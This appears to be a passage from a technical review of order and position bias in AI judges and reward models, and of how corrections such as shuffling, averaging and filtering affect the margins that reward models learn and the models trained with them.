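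With more items, the scores can rank two of them in the wrong order. If the worst of five comes first and the second worst comes last, the worst scores 1/2 and the second worst only 2/6. The paper tested this order on 50 people, who judged the sizes of five circles one at a time. At the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated the first one bigger. In another experiment, people who had just seen small circles rated five large circles 8.99 out of 10 on average, while people who had just seen large circles rated the same five 6.78.

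Without noise, insertion always recovers the true order. With noise of at most δ, it makes no mistakes as long as (t + 1)δ is below ½. A scale with steps of 0.1 rounds scores by at most 0.05, so if rounding is the only noise, the first eight insertions are always correct.

The paper tested its scoring model on people and its correction on simulated scores, but tested neither on AI judges. The scoring model fits poorly when a judge receives many answers in one prompt, because the judge has read them all before it writes the first grade. It would fit better if a developer showed the answers one at a time in a single conversation and collected a grade after each. Even then, a language model probably starts with some idea of what a good answer looks like, while the formula assumes it has none.

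Applying the correction to a judge without this drift would make the ranking worse. Suppose a judge with a fixed and accurate scale grades four answers from best to worst, giving 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The correction treats the second grade, 0.6, as about 2/3, which it interprets as "better than the first answer", so it places the second-best answer above the best. After all four grades, it ranks the best answer third. Developers could check for drift by having the judge grade the same answers in several orders and seeing whether the first grades cluster around the middle of the scale. The paper recommends using the corrected ranking to prompt further discussion, not to replace the scores.

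### The order of options in a scoring guide

The order of the grade descriptions in a scoring guide can also sway a judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured this effect by rotating five descriptions so that each grade occupied every position equally often. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first most often, at 27.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

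The paper compared three ways of collecting ten grades for each text: a balanced set of ten orders, ten random orders, and the usual order repeated ten times. The balanced set was the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the balanced and random grades agreed with human ratings about equally well, and in the other two the balanced grades were only slightly better. The balanced grades beat those from the usual order in 8 of the 12, mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias.

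Random orders may do so well because they also vary which descriptions are next to each other. In the balanced set, the description of grade 3 is only ever next to those of grades 2 and 4, as in the original list.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few orders. Using three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that using ten orders did, and using five achieved 87%. Repeating the same order ten times achieved only 8%, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same grade each time.

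On 15% to 41% of prompts, the choice between fixed and balanced orders changed which of four candidate answers scored highest. Position bias may not explain all of these changes. With a fixed order, the grader gives an answer nearly the same whole-number grade each time, so candidates can easily tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders usually separates them. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall position bias, yet its top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

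When one prompt asks for grades on several criteria, the order of the criteria also matters. It had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average grade by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Random and balanced orders again worked about equally well.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the descriptions left their bias towards particular positions almost unchanged, and rewriting the list as prose made it about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

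## What each correction leaves in preference data and reward models

A scalar reward model is trained on a judge's labels but not on the order in which the judge read the answers. Any order effect that remains after correction affects the model by changing the share of labels that each kind of answer wins. In the running example, that share determines exactly what the model learns.

### The margin a reward model learns

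*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on training image generators with AI verdicts, gives the standard loss for a scalar reward model. If r is the score that the model gives an answer, the loss for one labelled pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher. Training minimizes the average loss.

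Suppose a share p of the labels favours the better of two answers, and let m be the margin by which the better answer outscores the other. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p, so the model learns a margin equal to the log-odds of p. A judge usually labels each pair only once, so in practice p is the share of wins across many pairs whose answers differ in similar ways.

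The table applies this to the judge with γ = 1 and β = 1. The third column is for an answer that is better by 1, so the correct margin is 1. The last column is for two equally good answers from different sources.

| Labelling method | Average label for the better answer | Learned margin | Margin between equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no order effect | 73.1% | 1 | 0 |
| One call, shuffled | 69.0% | 0.80 | 0 |
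| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 69.0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 73.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Both orders, only agreeing pairs kept | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |
| One call, shuffled, position term fitted | 69.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Better source always first | 88.1% | 2 | 1 for the source shown first |
| Better source always second | 50.0% | 0 | 1 for the source shown first |

The two averaging rows assume that the developer trains on fractional labels. With a label of 0.69, the training loss is 69% of the loss for one winner plus 31% of the loss for the other. But many preference datasets store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. If the judge reports the probabilities in the running example and the developer records whichever answer has the higher average, the better answer is "chosen" every time. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so the data no longer limit the margin.

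To fit a position term, the developer changes the loss to

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + sβ)

where s is 1 if the judge saw the chosen answer first and −1 if it saw that answer second. The extra term accounts for the slot's contribution, which leaves a margin of 1 for quality. This works only if the dataset records the order and contains enough information to determine β.

Some real judges behave much like the one in the example. Chang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of images that people had already compared. It picked the image people preferred 86.6% of the time when that image came first and 45.1% when it came second, which gives a β of about 1. With a random order, its accuracy was 65.8%, and adding the log-odds from both orders raised this to 70.1%. A reward model would learn an average margin towards the preferred image of about 0.65 from the random-order labels and 0.85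 from the combined ones.

### Shrunken, doubled and false margins

When developers use a reward model to train another model, an error in the size of a reward margin does less harm than a margin that should not exist. A common form of training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If τ is the weight of the penalty and one kind of answer has a reward margin of m over another, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the other by e^(m/τ).

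Suppose half of a model's answers are better than the other half by 1, and τ is 0.5. With the correct margin of 1, training raises the share of better answers from 50% to 88%. The share rises to 83% with the margin of 0.80 from shuffled labels, and to 98% with the margin of 2 from filtered labels. The developer can correct the first of these errors by lowering the penalty τ to 0.4, and the second by raising it to 1.

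Some training methods remove the scale of the rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by 0.80 changes almost nothing. A small distortion remains because small quality gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones.

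A false margin is worse. If source A's answers always come first and source B's are equally good, the reward model learns a margin of 1 instead of 0 for whatever distinguishes A's answers, such as frequent headings. More data does not correct this error. The estimate would usually fall between 0.86 and 1.14 with 1,000 labels, and between 0.99 and 1.01 with 100,000.

The reward model then gives the extra point to any answer with headings, including answers that no judge compared. If half of a model's answers have headings at the start of training and τ is 0.5, training raises that share to 88%, although headings make the answers no better. Raising τ would weaken this effect, but it would also weaken the effect of every real difference in quality.

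### What filtering removes

Keeping only the pairs on which the judge agrees with itself changes which comparisons the reward model learns from. Take a dataset with equal numbers of pairs at four quality gaps, and assume that the judge's two verdicts on each pair are independent:

| Quality gap | Pairs kept | Share of the data before | Share after | Correct labels, one shuffled call | Correct labels after filtering |
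|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 25% | 16% | no better answer | no better answer |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 29% | 84.2% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 87% | 25% | 35% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

Pairs with a gap of 0 or 1 make up half of the original data but only 36% of the filtered data.

Filtering can be worthwhile because a label that ranks one of two equal answers higher is noise, and wrong labels do more harm when the training method fits every label closely. Filtering also makes sense when the developer needs a small set of reliable examples, for instance to teach a model the format of a judgment before further training.

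Filtering leaves a much smaller dataset. With a gap of 1, 1,000 judge calls produce 1,000 shuffled labels, of which about 690 are right. The same number of calls produces 500 swap pairs, and filtering leaves 250 labels, of which about 220 are right. The shuffled set covers four times as many pairs, which is useful if new pairs cost little and the training method tolerates noise.

Filtering does more harm when the reward model must later judge close comparisons. When a reward model is used to train a language model, it scores that model's answers to the same prompt, which are often similar in quality. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the language model also moves away from the answers in the original data as it trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model trained on filtered data may still work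 if the features that separate good answers from bad ones also separate good answers from slightly better ones. But if obvious errors decide the lopsided pairs and fine points of argument decide the close ones, the reward model will learn mostly about obvious errors from the filtered data.

The filter can also change the mix of tasks. Suppose β is 1.5 on coding prompts and 0.5 on writing prompts, and every pair has a quality gap of 1. The judge gives the same verdict in both orders for 40% of the coding pairs and 58% of the writing pairs, so filtering a dataset with equal numbers of each leaves it 41% coding. The mix of criteria can shift in the same way. Zarei and colleagues tested judges of summaries and found them far less consistent about informativeness than about fluency, so filtering those verdicts would leave relatively more labels about fluency.

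Filtering leaves other biases in the data and can amplify them. It doubles a length bias, for example, just as it doubles the quality gap. If the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer of two equally good answers in both orders, the longer answer has a log-odds margin of 1 among the agreeing pairs.

Developers who train judges by reinforcement learning often filter out easy examples instead. For *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the examples on which their starting model gave the right verdict in all eight attempts, because the model had little left to learn from them. A developer who applies both filters would first discard many of the close pairs and then the easiest pairs.

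*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses both filtering and averaging. Its judge, Rubric-ARM, first labels pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Of these pairs, the developers keep only those with the same winner in both orders. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, so filtering doubles the log-odds there too, and the trained model moves further from its starting point than the judge's preferences justify.

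In a second kind of training, Rubric-ARM compares each new answer with a reference answer in both orders and uses the average of the two verdicts as the reward, so nothing is discarded. Both kinds of training improved the language model, but the paper does not compare filtering with averaging.

### Pairwise reward models can copy the slot preference

Shuffling protects a pairwise reward model from order effects less well than it protects a scalar one. A scalar model can learn only the average of the better answer's win rates in the two slots. A pairwise model reads the answers in order, so it can learn the win rate for each slot and reproduce the judge's preference for the first.

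Adding a swapped copy of each example, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model, prevents this. Answers in the first slot then win exactly half of the examples, and the better answer wins 69.0% of the time from either slot, but the margin is still 0.80.

A pairwise model is most at risk of learning answer order when the data file always lists the chosen answer first, because it can then predict every label from position alone.

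The Rubric-ARM researchers measured how much response order affects five already trained pairwise reward models. They ran each model on six benchmarks with the responses in their original order, reversed, and shuffled. RRM-7B, from *Reward Reasoning Model*, was by far the most sensitive. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, it scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, a change of 46.2 percentage points. On IFBench, a similar benchmark, the change was 44.0 points.

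If each order always put the correct response in the same slot, the PPE-IFEval scores imply that β had a magnitude of about 1 and that quality added only about 0.14 to the log-odds of the correct response. RRM-7B scored 51.0% when the researchers shuffled the responses, so it could barely tell which one followed the instructions, and its slot preference decided most of the comparisons.

For each model, the researchers took the difference between its highest and lowest score on each of six benchmarks, then averaged the differences. The average was 22.1 points for RRM-7B, 6.2 and 4.6 for two versions of another reward model, RM-R1-7B, and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM. These differences can understate the order effect, because flips towards the first slot cancel flips towards the second.

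Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, counted flips directly for three reward models that compare videos. On their own benchmark of pairs rated by art experts, an existing model, UnifiedReward, flipped on 29.9% of pairs, and their two new models flipped on 16.4% and 21.1%. The new model that flipped more often writes out its reasoning before deciding, though it was slightly more accurate than the other. On a second benchmark, all three models flipped on 10% to 11% of pairs, so the new models' advantage did not carry over.

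### Training a judge to ignore order

Shuffling the responses can also reduce a judge's position bias during training. Rubric-ARM rewarded its judge for matching known labels and showed it the two responses in random order. A judge that always picks the first response is then right only half the time, so it can get a higher reward only by using the content of the responses.

The paper credits this shuffling with greatly reducing position bias, but its results don't isolate the effect because there is no version of Rubric-ARM trained without shuffling. An earlier model, Rubric-RM, which learned by imitating example judgments without reinforcement learning, already varied by only 2.5 points on average. The drop to 1.3 with Rubric-ARM could come from the shuffling, from better judgment in general, or partly from chance, since the judge samples its verdicts with some randomness.

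Training a judge on both orders of each pair does not guarantee that it will be unbiased either. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise reward model for creative writing in Chinese. They began with 1,000 pairs whose better text was already known, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each pair in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. The researchers kept the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly both times, and trained their model on both orders of each. The resulting model favoured the second text, although Claude had favoured the first.

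Reinforcement learning then moved the model's choices towards an even split. Jia and colleagues also added a weight that gives less credit for correct verdicts for the text in the slot the model currently favours. If the model picks the first text in 60 of 100 verdicts, a correct verdict for the first text counts 0.8 times as much as usual, and one for the second counts 1.2 times as much.

The split between slots approached 50% even without the weight. The weight's visible benefit was that the split varied less from batch to batch. Because the weight depends on the whole batch, it does not reward the model for giving the same verdict after the two outputs swap slots. A model that favours the first slot on some prompts and the second on others could still split its verdicts evenly and so satisfy the weight completely. Jia and colleagues report the split but not how often a swap changes the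 verdict.

*ConsistRM* trains a judge without human labels by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. For each pair, the judge gives eight verdicts. The training program averages them, adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the total as the new label. Verdicts that match this label earn 1 and the others lose 1. If the total is zero, there is no reward. A matching verdict can earn another 0.1 if its written explanation is among those most similar to the rest.

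The program does not compare verdicts across swapped orders. If a judge picked the first answer all eight times, its verdicts would all agree, so in principle this method could strengthen a preference for answers in a particular position.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, and averaged the results over two benchmarks. A small Qwen3 model improved from 59.9% to 65.2% with their method, *ConsistRM*, but only to 61.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. A judge can raise this score just by becoming more accurate, so it helps to compare it with the usual score from a single order. On RewardBench, the difference between the two scores fell from 8.9 points to 6.1 with *ConsistRM*, but only to 8.6 with ordinary training. If the better answer comes first half the time in the single-order test, the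 flip rate is twice this difference, so it fell from about 18% to about 12% with *ConsistRM*.

Clearer instructions can also reduce the order effect without training the judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested image judges whose preferences differed by 30.2 to 34.6 points between the forward and reverse orders. The paper's method has a model write explicit criteria and adds them to the judge's prompt. Criteria written without human examples reduced the gap only to 27.8 to 31.6 points, but criteria based on human preferences reduced it to 8.9 to 10.3. When the researchers used this judge to train an image generator, they ran the judge once per pair, which leaves any remaining order effect in the rewards.

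A more drastic remedy is to change how the model processes the two answers. In most language models, each word can draw only on the text before it, so only the second answer's representation can depend on the other answer. PINE (position-invariant inference) lets both answers draw on each other and replaces their order in the prompt with an order based on how strongly the model attends to each. Swapping the answers then can't change the verdict, because the calculation stays the same.

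PINE avoids the weakness of blocking all attention between the candidates, which reduced accuracy to chance when Zhang and colleagues tried it on an 18-option task. If a judge kept its sensitivity to quality under PINE, one call per pair would give labels with the correct margin. But PINE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell a judge as an online service don't normally provide.

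### One order or two as a training reward

Chang and colleagues tested whether judging in both orders leads to a better trained model. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, and varied only how they turned the judge's answers into rewards. For each prompt, the generator made eight images. In the pairwise versions, the judge compared every pair, and an image's reward was the share of its seven comparisons it won.

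The measure of success was how often a separate model of human preferences ranked the trained generator's image above the original generator's. The table gives averages over 16 training runs of 200 steps and over eight other runs of 600 steps.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of eight images | 1 | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| List, averaged over rotations | 8 | 62.1% | 67.2% |
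| Pairs, one order | 28 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Pairs, both orders, summed log-odds | 56 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

In the one-order version, the lower-numbered image in each pair always came first. The image shown first won 62.5% of the 716,800 comparisons. The first of the eight images, which was always shown first, had an average reward of 0.625. The average fell with each later image, down to 0.376 for the eighth, which was always shown second. When each pair was judged in both orders and the log-odds were summed, the average was 0.50 for every image.

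After 200 steps, one-order judging was 3.84 points below this two-order method (95% interval 0.2 to 7.5). In eight more runs of each version, the difference was 3.4 points (interval 0.5 to 6.4). In a separate comparison, people preferred images from the two-order generator 54.6% of the time.

Chang and colleagues describe these results as consistent with harm from the order effect, but they do not claim to have shown that it was the cause. Their caution is reasonable because an image's number is unrelated to its content, so a fixed order here works much like a random one. It gives no style of image a lasting advantage, and the false rewards are noise that tends to average out over many prompts. The noise is also modest, since the advantage of an early number would account for only about 6% of the variation in rewards if the judge ranked eight images without contradicting itself.

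The vote-counting version, which also gives every image each slot equally often, beat one-order judging by only 0.6 points. Replacing votes with summed log-odds, which leave fewer ties, added another 3.2 points, but that gain is uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.9. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that balancing the order by itself improves training, and somewhat better evidence for balancing the order and also using the judge's probabilities.

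Averaging lists over eight rotations produced a larger gain of 7.1 points over a single list. Part of that gain may come from averaging eight readings instead of using one, which would reduce noise even for a judge with no order effect.

The two-order reward also did better with another judge, a version of UnifiedReward, but this result is less certain. The reward scored 2.2 points higher than an existing one-order reward over eight runs, a difference that chance could explain. In the test on image pairs, this judge was much less sensitive to order than Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracies of 68.4% and 61.0% in the two orders.

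None of these training studies compares filtered, averaged and shuffled labels under otherwise equal conditions. Chang and colleagues did not test a version that discards the pairs on which the judge disagrees with itself. The closest they came to shuffling was a series of knockouts, redrawn at random before each round, which reached 60.4%. That version used 21 calls and a different scoring rule, so its lower result is weak evidence about shuffling. The summed log-odds method does not directly test the learned margins, because it counts every win equally, however strong the judge's preference.

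Each training step took 81.2 seconds with two-order judging, compared with 43.6 seconds for a single list, because the generator had to wait for 56 verdicts instead of one. When Chang and colleagues gave the one-order version the same total computing time, it still performed worse.
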